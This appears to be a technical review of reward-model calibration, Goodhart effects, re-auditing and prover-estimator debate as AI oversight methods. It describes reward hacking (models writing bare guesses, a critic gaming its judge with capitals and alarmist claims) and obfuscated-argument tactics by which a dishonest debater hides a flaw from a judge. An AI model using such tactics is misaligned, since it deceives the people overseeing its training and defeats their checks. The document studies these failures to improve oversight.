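A reward model can pass the audit even if all its top-scoring answers are wrong. Suppose it scores 10,000 answers and gives 100 of them a score of 1, and all 100 are wrong. They add 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the error, which is within the tolerance, but an optimizer that keeps the top 1 percent gets only wrong answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure errors relative to each cell, but their definition exempts a fraction α of each group, and these 100 answers could be the exempt part of the population. The audit would find them if they made up most of a smaller group in the class that was large enough to count.

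Under the stronger guarantee of Haghtalab and colleagues, with its square-root tolerance and larger data requirement, the overestimate is at most α/√Pr(S).

| Share selected | Limit with the same tolerance for every group | Limit with the square-root tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | None | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | None | 1 |

Selecting by an audited score is dangerous because it concentrates whatever error the audit tolerated. If the score were exactly calibrated, selection would do no harm, since cases that score 0.9 would succeed 90 percent of the time no matter how few of them the optimizer kept.

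### Three kinds of pressure

An optimizer can choose audited cases by score, choose among them using information outside the auditor's class, or produce new cases that nobody audited. The guarantee fully covers only choosing by score.

| Pressure | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by score or by membership in a group in the class | A bank lends to the top-scoring tenth of tenants | Overestimate of at most α/Pr(S) |
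| Choosing with information outside the class | The lender who counts all three attributes | None |
| Producing new inputs | A language model learns to write unusual answers | Only if the change is a reweighting that the class contains |

A smaller tolerance doesn't help against outside information. In the three-attribute example, the flat score had no error on the auditor's groups but was wrong by 0.4 for every borrower.

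The guarantee sometimes still holds when the mix of inputs changes. If no case becomes more than B times as common as it was in the audited population, and the class contains the function that describes the change, the same calculation limits the average overestimate to B × α. Selecting the top tenth gives B = 10. Training a language model can easily exceed any such B. For example, a phrase that the original model wrote in one answer in a million, and the trained model writes in every answer, has become a million times as common. The link between input and outcome may also change, as with the false letters from employers, and then no reweighting of the audited population describes the change.

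Developers often penalize the trained model for moving away from the original one, usually by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes each of its answers than the original did. The divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, if the trained model keeps only a tenth of the original answers in their old proportions, and about 4.6 if it keeps only a hundredth. A limit on divergence therefore restricts this kind of selection, but because divergence is an average, the model can still occasionally write something the original would almost never write.

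In experiments on simulated robots, the effect of calibration depended on overlap with the audited data. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses data recorded under other policies to estimate how well a new control policy would perform. When the effective sample size was high, meaning that much of the recorded data was usable for judging the new policy, calibration reduced the average error by 80.8 percent. When it was low, calibration increased the error by 16.8 percent.

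### Mild and severe Goodhart effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how far one can optimize a measure before it stops helping. In their basic model, the measure equals the true goal plus an independent error, and an optimizer keeps only the cases with the highest measured values. The result depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

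- If both the goal and the error follow normal distributions, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, although the measure becomes slowly less informative.
- If the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the average goal rises to a plateau and stays there. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart effect.
- If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, so that huge errors are not very rare, the average goal rises and then falls back to where it started. Among the top cases, a higher measure then goes with a lower goal, which is a *strong* Goodhart effect.

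The fall occurs because, under a power law, errors above a high threshold tend to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. A case with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach the top scores, so it also tends to overshoot the cutoff by more.

Selecting the cases that score highest on a measure may backfire once the selected share is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to safely select roughly the top one in 50 billion. Like the bound α/Pr(S), these figures compare the size of the error with the share selected, but the danger also depends on how the errors are distributed.

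The error may also depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example where the worst cases have the thickest error tails. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet stricter selection makes the goal infinitely bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when both goal and error have light tails. This probably holds only for some forms of dependence, because *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that even normal errors can make selection worse than a random choice if they vary most where the true reward is low.

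Exact calibration would remove these effects in a fixed population. A calibrated score equals the average value of the goal among cases with the same measure, so if extreme measures go with mediocre results, those cases get mediocre scores. But the auditor has to see enough extreme cases to learn this. Gui and colleagues study *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of scores nearly half the time. An error confined to the top 0.1 percent changes the average result by at most 0.01 when N is 10, but by up to 0.63 when N is 1,000.

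They also prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if the true quality of answers falls at some point as their score rank rises. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, such as Platt scaling, can't fix this because it never changes which answer has the highest score.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. With three others, choosing from 32 answers was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than taking one at random. Using half the data to choose a cap on the number of answers raised correctness on the other half by an average of 9.2 points in the six coding exceptions.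 Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the risky cases about as well as their tail measure did. The results apply only up to 32 answers, since the tests could not detect errors further out in the tail.

### Whether calibrated uncertainty defeats Goodhart's law

Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the *regressional* kind, selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise. In the *extremal* kind, optimization reaches cases where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. In the *causal* kind, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and in the *adversarial* kind, other people exploit the measure. They say the regressional kind seems easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to replace each measurement with the expected value of the goal given that measurement.

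Some researchers hope this solution extends further. A system that is unsure what people want could assign probabilities to several possible objectives and maximize the expected value across them. If the probabilities are right, the plan that looks best will not predictably turn out worse than estimated.

Bayes' rule makes estimates right on average only if the starting assumptions are right. If none of the system's hypotheses is true, its estimates can remain biased however much evidence it sees. A calibration requirement helps by comparing estimates directly with results. If plans rated above 0.95 have turned out to be worth 0.6 on average, the system lowers those ratings and chooses something else. A plan unlike anything tried before has no record to compare against, so calibration addresses regressional Goodhart much better than extremal Goodhart.

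Another objection is that maximizing an average over objectives can sacrifice the correct one. Suppose the system gives the right objective a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. A plan worth 0 on the right objective and 1 on the wrong one has an expected value of 0.6, which beats a plan worth 0.5 on both. Defenders reply that an uncertain system would have good reason to ask people before choosing such a plan. That is an advantage, but asking takes time and effort, and eventually the remaining candidate objectives may differ only on cases that people can't judge.

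### Auditing again after each round

One response to new inputs is to repeat the audit after each round of optimization. The auditor samples cases that the optimizer now produces or selects, collects their true outcomes, and corrects the score before the next round.

Auditing the selected cases can require far fewer outcomes than a very precise audit at the start. Suppose an optimizer keeps the top 1 percent and the auditor will accept an average overestimate of 0.1. A single audit in advance then needs α = 0.001, which takes about a billion outcomes at the 1/ε³ rate from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, leaving out constants and logarithms. A fresh audit of the selected cases with a tolerance of 0.1 takes about a thousand, so ten rounds take about ten thousand. Better algorithms have made repeated audits more realistic. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*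 (2025) notes that earlier efficient methods needed at least on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ outcomes, or ten billion per round at the same tolerance.

Auditing a score requires outcomes to compare it with, and these can be slow or difficult to obtain. Running a program against its tests takes seconds, but a loan takes years to repay, and a human judge may not be able to assess a long answer reliably. Each audit also covers the optimizer's previous behavior, so the next round of optimization can exploit whatever errors remain.

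The rounds are not guaranteed to end, because the limit on the number of corrections holds only for a fixed population. When the optimizer changes the population, the squared error can rise again.

Online multicalibration algorithms can handle changing cases, but they limit only the total error over the sequence. A total error of 10,000 over a million cases averages 0.01 per case, but all of it could fall on the last 10,000 cases, which may matter most if the optimizer is strongest at the end. Grouping cases by round would help but require more data.

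*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a practical method related to re-auditing. The paper's reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The method feeds the language model's internal states to the reward model during training, so that the reward model adapts as the language model changes. This may make a fixed pattern harder to exploit, but it does not guarantee calibration.

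### What "calibrated" means for reward models

Several recent papers describe their rewards as calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) comes closest to the meaning used here. Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward is the probability that an answer to a math problem is correct, as estimated by a model their own company, FuturixAI, built. They adjusted it with 1,024 labeled answers from other language models, then kept it fixed while training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. They compared it with other rewards under the same training settings and scored the results on 500 held-out problems using the correct answers.

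| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated reward | 76.8% |
| Checking against the correct answer | 76.9% |

The calibrated reward worked about as well as the answer key. Its average calibration error was 0.074 on the 25,600 answers the small model wrote during training, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge adjusted on the same labels. The 1.3-point difference in final accuracy between training with the calibrated reward and training with the ordinary judge was within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produces a better model. One reason the difference was small is that 57 percent of the time, the model's eight answers to a problem were all right or all wrong, which gave it little to learn from with either reward.

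A second run used only problems that the original model usually failed. The reward averaged 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. Training still raised accuracy to 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for the answer key. The original audit could have revealed this overconfidence if it had included a group for hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the reward on about a hundred labeled hard answers, in effect a small re-audit.

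They also found that, before adjustment, answers scoring above 0.9 were right only 74 percent of the time on programming tasks, compared with 87 percent on math. They suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't detect the rare input that makes the code fail. Gui and colleagues found their failures on the same programming tasks, so the two findings are not independent.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's calibrated reward as the share of the original model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. Win rates, as scored by a larger model, improved by 3 to 8 percent over earlier methods when the system picked the best or the worst of several responses. But this reward is a rank, so it has no fixed relation to quality. If the original model gets a question wrong every time, its wrong answers still receive an average reward of 0.5.

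Some papers use "calibration" in other senses. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses it for tuning the weights of several combined models on a few samples with trusted scores. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses it for adjusting the reward with a reference model. The resulting answers won 78.1 percent of comparisons with those of a standard method, as judged by another model and counting ties as half. Neither kind of calibration shows whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of success.

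In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) measured the trained model's calibration instead of the reward's. After Sahoo rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, the model's calibration error on exam questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance.

### Group guarantees and distinguishers in training

No published work appears to have trained a language model on a reward that is multicalibrated or outcome-indistinguishable in the technical sense. Two papers from October 2026 come close in different ways.

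In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let a system give different users different responses from a fixed list. Each user belongs to one or more groups and supplies a single comparison between two responses. The method learns a policy such that, in every group, no fixed way of choosing responses is much preferred to it on average. The allowed error in a group shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from its members, so a group with 1 percent of users needs ten times as many users overall as a group with 10 percent to get the same error bound.

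*Distortion* is the average satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed choice divided by what it actually gets. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that treats everyone alike. The guarantee applies to preferences over a known list, so it doesn't cover a model that learns to write responses nobody has compared.

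*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses a distinguisher's judgment as a reward. A stronger "teacher" model reads a student model's answer and estimates the probability that a model like itself wrote it. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. Changing whether an answer was correct affected the reward much more than adding a formatting prefix did, even though the teacher was asked only about the answer's source.

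This student has to fool only one distinguisher, the teacher, instead of a whole class. It may therefore learn to exploit whatever the teacher fails to detect, unless the teacher improves along with the student, as the auditor does in some proposals for debate between AI systems.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong target

Even a perfect audit compares predictions only with the outcome someone recorded. Let y be the recorded outcome and z the outcome that people want. Within any cell,

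E[z − p] = E[z − y] + E[y − p].

Calibration limits the last term but does not change the gap between z and y. An optimizer that raises p can widen that gap, because it may favor exactly the cases where a good record does not mean a good result.

Adding more recorded outcomes can make this worse. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the sum of two rewards, one for correct answers and one for short ones. Brevity is easier to achieve than correctness, and some models learned to write only a guess. Under the summed reward, one model solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts. It solved 58.1% when short answers earned extra credit only if they were also correct. Each reward measured what it was supposed to measure, so auditing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

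Sometimes the desired outcome has never occurred. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, give the example of a woman journalist whose chances of success are lower if her news organization is hostile to women. A predictor trained on the hostile organization's records can be perfectly calibrated and still discourage employers from hiring her.

One question is when a learner can use outcomes in this world to learn probabilities for a better one. Someone first has to specify a *corrective transformation*, a rule that turns each person's true probability into the probability they would have in the better world. The learner sees only real outcomes, but its predictor must be multicalibrated with respect to the transformed probabilities.

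Suppose everyone's coin were tossed in advance, so that each true probability became 0 or 1. Nobody who sees only one outcome per person could distinguish this predetermined world from the original. Dwork and colleagues prove that the better world's probabilities can be learned if and only if the transformation gives large groups the same average predictions in the original and predetermined worlds.

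Suppose the rule adds 0.2 to the probabilities of a disadvantaged group, capped at 1. If every member has a true probability of 0.5, the new average is 0.7. If half of them are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, the new average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The records look the same in both cases, so no learner can determine which average is right.

A different rule raises the disadvantaged group's average to match another group's. Suppose the disadvantaged group repays 50 percent of the time and the other group 60 percent, and the rule replaces each probability p in the disadvantaged group with 0.2 + 0.8p. The group's average rises to 0.6 whether its members all have a probability of 0.5 or are split evenly between 0 and 1. For the hundred borrowers, whose average is also 0.5, the rule changes 0.8 to 0.84 and 0.2 to 0.36.

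To train such a predictor, the learner divides the real records into batches and treats each batch as coming from a world where the coins have already landed. It then applies the rule to these batches to simulate outcomes from the better world, and runs an ordinary multicalibration algorithm on those outcomes. The transformation is still an assumption, because records from the hostile news organization don't contain evidence of how many more women would succeed at a supportive one. A wrong correction would therefore pass the same audit as a right one.

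## Debate with an estimator matched to its opponent

An optimizer that can compute more than the auditor can exploit gaps in a fixed class of tests. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) instead takes the tests from the optimizer itself. In this method for training AI systems, one model argues for an answer, and a second model gives probabilities that the first can't distinguish from the truth. This is probably the clearest use of outcome indistinguishability in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

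### Debate as a training method

Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers, which requires someone to judge them. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for answers too complex for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person judges only the point where the argument ends, and that judgment determines both systems' rewards.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the change and the other looks for flaws. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a software library. The writer quotes the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only which version the live system runs,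 without understanding the rest of the code.

The 2018 proposal included a proof that such debates could let a polynomial-time judge settle every problem in PSPACE. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

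A standard illustration uses a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess which interval to challenge, and the dishonest one divides that interval into ten more. When the intervals are small enough for the judge to check, the debate has almost certainly reached one that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

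Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. They also describe a general method. A debater defending a false claim F can choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and otherwise the second is, so the opponent can find the error only by working out whether A is true. Repeating this on each assertion for ten rounds gives 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false.

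An honest argument can look much the same if it is long and every step has to hold. A dishonest opponent can say that it surely contains an error without saying where. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments and found that judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

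Making the debaters write out the whole argument would avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own computation is short.

### The rounds of the debate

In prover-estimator debate, the *prover* argues for an answer, and its opponent, the *estimator*, only has to judge how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw as in earlier forms of debate.

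1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from them, combined by an agreed rule such as "all must be true", produces a simulated verdict on the claim.
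4. The bet pays the difference between this verdict, counted as 1 or 0, and the estimator's earlier probability. If the prover bet in the wrong direction, it pays instead. A bet of "about right" pays nothing.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the simulated verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover wins. If the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 0.6 for the claim, betting "too high" wins 0.3 times the stake on average.

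The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, which protects an honest prover. An estimator that lies at the start must at some point move close to the truth or face the human judge. The prover wins that round, and it wins more than it could have lost in all the earlier rounds combined.

An example with a single hidden flaw shows how the estimator handles a dishonest debater. Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither side can do better than guess which. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0. It gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and ensures that every draw contains exactly one false subclaim. The simulated verdict is then always no, which matches the claim's probability of 0.

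Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's probability of 0.9 is only 0.1 too low. If the prover bets "too low", it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so it averages zero. If it hides the flaw again among ten smaller subclaims, the estimator spreads the remaining 0.1 chance of a flaw across them, and each probability is typically off by 0.01. With q subclaims per round, the typical error is 1/q after one round and 1/q² after two.

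### Building the estimator from the prover

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists for any fixed prover strategy. They require answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities to be outcome-indistinguishable from the true answers. The distinguishers are tests that run the prover's strategy a few times and do a modest amount of further computation. The prover's bets and its choice of subclaim are such tests, so a prover that could win on average could also distinguish the estimator's draws from the true answers.

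The construction resembles the correction loop for OI predictors, but it adjusts a separate probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers to the subclaims. It continues while some test has an advantage of at least δ.

This is a form of *online gradient descent*, a standard method that reduces a changing loss in small steps. The loss at each step is the advantage of the test that exposed the estimator. A known theorem limits the average loss over T steps to about 3√(2^q/T). Since every step has a loss of at least δ, the procedure takes at most 9 × 2^q/δ² steps. With q = 4 subclaims and δ = 0.1, that is 14,400. The limit doesn't depend on how many strategies the prover could have used, which matters because a large neural network can represent a huge number of them.

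In the earlier example, a lender who counted three attributes could exploit an auditor who checked only two. Here, if the prover can count three attributes, the test class includes that ability, so the estimator has to withstand it. This protection disappears if the estimator can't run the prover or something equally capable. In comments on a summary of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that the two sides should be the same model or similar ones. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

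Nobody can carry out the construction, because finding a test that exposes the estimator requires the true answers. The proof shows that an estimator of limited size exists, and training would have to find it by trial and error.

### What the payoffs guarantee

The guarantee has two parts. The first, *completeness*, applies when the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, a condition explained below. By answering honestly, the prover then gets an expected reward of at least (1 − ε)/n on most questions, whatever the estimator does, where n is the length of the question in bits and ε is a small tolerance.

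*Soundness* means that lying pays less. For every prover strategy, some estimator limits the prover's average earnings to

Pr[the prover's answer is correct]/n + η.

In the corrected July 2026 version of the paper, this estimator can use a circuit of size O(q2^{3q}nd²/η²), where d is the number of rounds and each gate may run the prover. The bound in the 2025 version was O(q2^{2q}nd²/η²).

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, an honest prover earns at least 0.00099. A prover that is right half the time earns at most 0.0005 + η, so η must be well below 0.0005 to distinguish the two. Because η must shrink in proportion to 1/n, the bound on the estimator's size grows as n³. The estimator can therefore have far more computing power than the prover, even though the paper calls the two "comparable".

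The 2025 version states that when training settles, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly, or more than 96 percent at ε = 0.01. This is an average over questions, so the wrong answers could all be on a rare type of question that matters most.

Developers could also use the prover's earnings to check whether training worked. If the models can't find stable arguments they know how to defend, the earnings stay below the level that honesty would guarantee. Stability is needed only for completeness, so a prover with an unstable argument may fail to get credit for a true answer but doesn't gain by giving a false one.

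The dependence on q is the most serious drawback. The estimator needs a probability for every combination of answers, so the factor 2^{3q} is about a billion for ten subclaims and a billion billion for twenty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, but the formula in their 2025 version gives a q on the order of 12,800 for an argument of n² steps and ε = 0.1. They leave open whether an estimator could be much smaller than the bound.

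In return, the debate needs fewer repetitions. With n = 1,000 and an argument of n³ steps, a critic who challenged steps at random would find a single flawed step about once in a billion debates. In prover-estimator debate, the rewards for honest and dishonest play differ by about 1/n, so roughly a thousand debates give a useful training signal.

### Linked subclaims

The 2025 version of the paper mishandled subclaims whose truth is linked, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026. The two assertions from the recipe for obfuscation, "A" and "if A, then F", illustrate the problem. Exactly one of them is true, and neither debater knows which.

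In the 2025 protocol, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability that depended on the answers drawn for earlier ones. If the answer drawn for A was true, the second assertion got probability 0, and if it was false, the second assertion got probability 1. But the draw is independent of whether A is actually true, so the second assertion is true half the time in either case. A prover who always picked the second assertion could bet "too low" against 0 and "too high" against 1, and win half the stake on average.

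The estimator could ignore the link and assign 0.5 to each assertion regardless of the draw. Both would then be true in a quarter of draws, although the estimator had given the claim itself a probability of 0. The prover could bet on that inconsistency. A quarter of the stake in the opening round is at least what the theorem guarantees an honest prover.

The next round should instead start from the subclaim's probability averaged over all draws. In the example, this is 0.5 for both assertions, and the estimator can still ensure that each draw makes exactly one of them true. The prover then has nothing to exploit. However, a dishonest estimator can link its errors in the same way, and the stability condition has to allow for that.

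### Stable and unstable arguments

Suppose an honest prover supports a true claim with 99 subclaims that must all hold. A dishonest estimator can give the claim a probability of 0, give each subclaim about 0.99, and make one of them false in every draw. The prover knows that all 99 are true but can point only to errors of about 0.01. An honest estimator uses the same defense to protect itself from a hidden flaw.

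An argument is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability can change the claim's probability by at most ρε. When the claim requires every subclaim to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, here 99.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a literature review that accepts a claim if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers do. Overturning the majority would take at least 17 errors among the 66. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is 6.6, so the chance of 17 or more is at most 6.6/17, or 39 percent, even if the errors always occur together. Here ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error overturns it and ρ is 50.

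If the errors were independent, the chance of 17 or more would be about 0.02 percent. The 2025 condition was close to this calculation because it required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the claim. Barnes notes in the comments on the summary that this requirement excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

Barnes praises the technical work but doesn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. The original difficulty was to distinguish honest arguments that are long and fragile from dishonest ones, and prover-estimator debate rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply in effect that fragile arguments deserve suspicion when their steps depend on fuzzy human judgment. They compare stability to checking whether the conclusion of a scientific meta-analysis survives dropping any one study. That standard is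 reasonable for a literature review but less so for mathematics, where long chains of certain steps are normal.

They also show how to stabilize a fragile argument by repeating parts of it with fresh, independent evidence and taking a majority vote at every level. With three votes at each of five levels, every human judgment needs 3⁵ = 243 independent pieces of evidence. The protocol can't check that they are independent. If they aren't, the majority may be wrong, and the method can reward a false answer. With this repair, safety as well as usefulness depends on an assumption that somebody must verify by other means.

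### The same arguments without an estimator

Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover says whether each subclaim is true or false. The opponent calculates ρ from these answers and the agreed rule. If ρ is above a fixed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

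In the literature review, the opponent picks one of the 66 supporting papers. If the claim is false, at least 17 of them are wrong, so the opponent has at least about a 26 percent chance of picking a false one. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the opponent has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in each debate. Repeating the debate several thousand times makes it very likely that the opponent will catch the lie, whereas checking everything would require examining 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final claims.

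The opponent needs to understand only the structure of the argument, not which subclaims are true, and needs no circuit exponential in q. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In the original protocol, the estimator may have to change its strategy whenever the prover does. Li and colleagues also prove that if debaters and judges can use human judgment only by asking questions, any protocol for such an argument needs on the order of ρ^d questions.

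Outcome indistinguishability was therefore one way to reach this result, but not a necessary one. For stable arguments, a critic who checks at random does as well as an estimator matched to its opponent, and with a stronger guarantee. Neither protocol works for unstable arguments. Li and colleagues suggest that progress may require using the opponent's ability to solve problems, or some access to human judgment beyond asking questions.

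### Trusting the final judgment

Both protocols treat the last human judgment as correct. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the summary, asks what happens if people consistently rate cheerful claims as more probable. The prover could word its subclaims to exploit this, and the estimator would lose whether it disagreed with the judge or contradicted itself to agree. Irving accepts that systematic errors can make the result unsafe even if the debate works perfectly. Irving worries, for example, about using such methods to supervise automated safety research, since people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

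Two recent experiments give different impressions of debate judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used 68 dialogues about short mysteries, in most of which one side exploited a bias such as anchoring or deference to jargon. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges started with a true or false view of unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life, and then saw debates. People revised their mistakes but the weaker models did not, which is a problem for any plan to use a weaker model as the final judge.

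*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that honest debaters who follow the rules can still cause harm by disclosing undesirable information through the transcript. The payoffs reward correct answers, so they do not prevent this.

### Experiments with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, and larger models acted as the final judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration, to improve its Brier score, and the prover in every fifth iteration.

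Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and its calibration did not steadily improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the question and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5.

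Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favor honesty in theory may not be learnable in practice, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. The second point is hard to establish with such small models, short debates and noisy judges. They also trained the estimator on the judge's labels, not on what the prover could exploit, and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment doesn't test the protocol's main claim, though it does show that the protocol is hard to implement.

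A simpler form of debate has worked better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, another criticized the solutions, and a third judged them. When the solver trained against the judge alone, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose higher and then leveled off. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy between training against the judge alone and training with the correct answers as the reward.

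The critic learned to game the judge too. It wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws. In preliminary runs without a length limit on the critic's visible output, accuracy collapsed. The limit prevented this, but it may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Prover-estimator debate would rule out this kind of gaming because its estimator gives the judge numbers instead of arguments. But nobody has shown that a trained estimator can produce good numbers.
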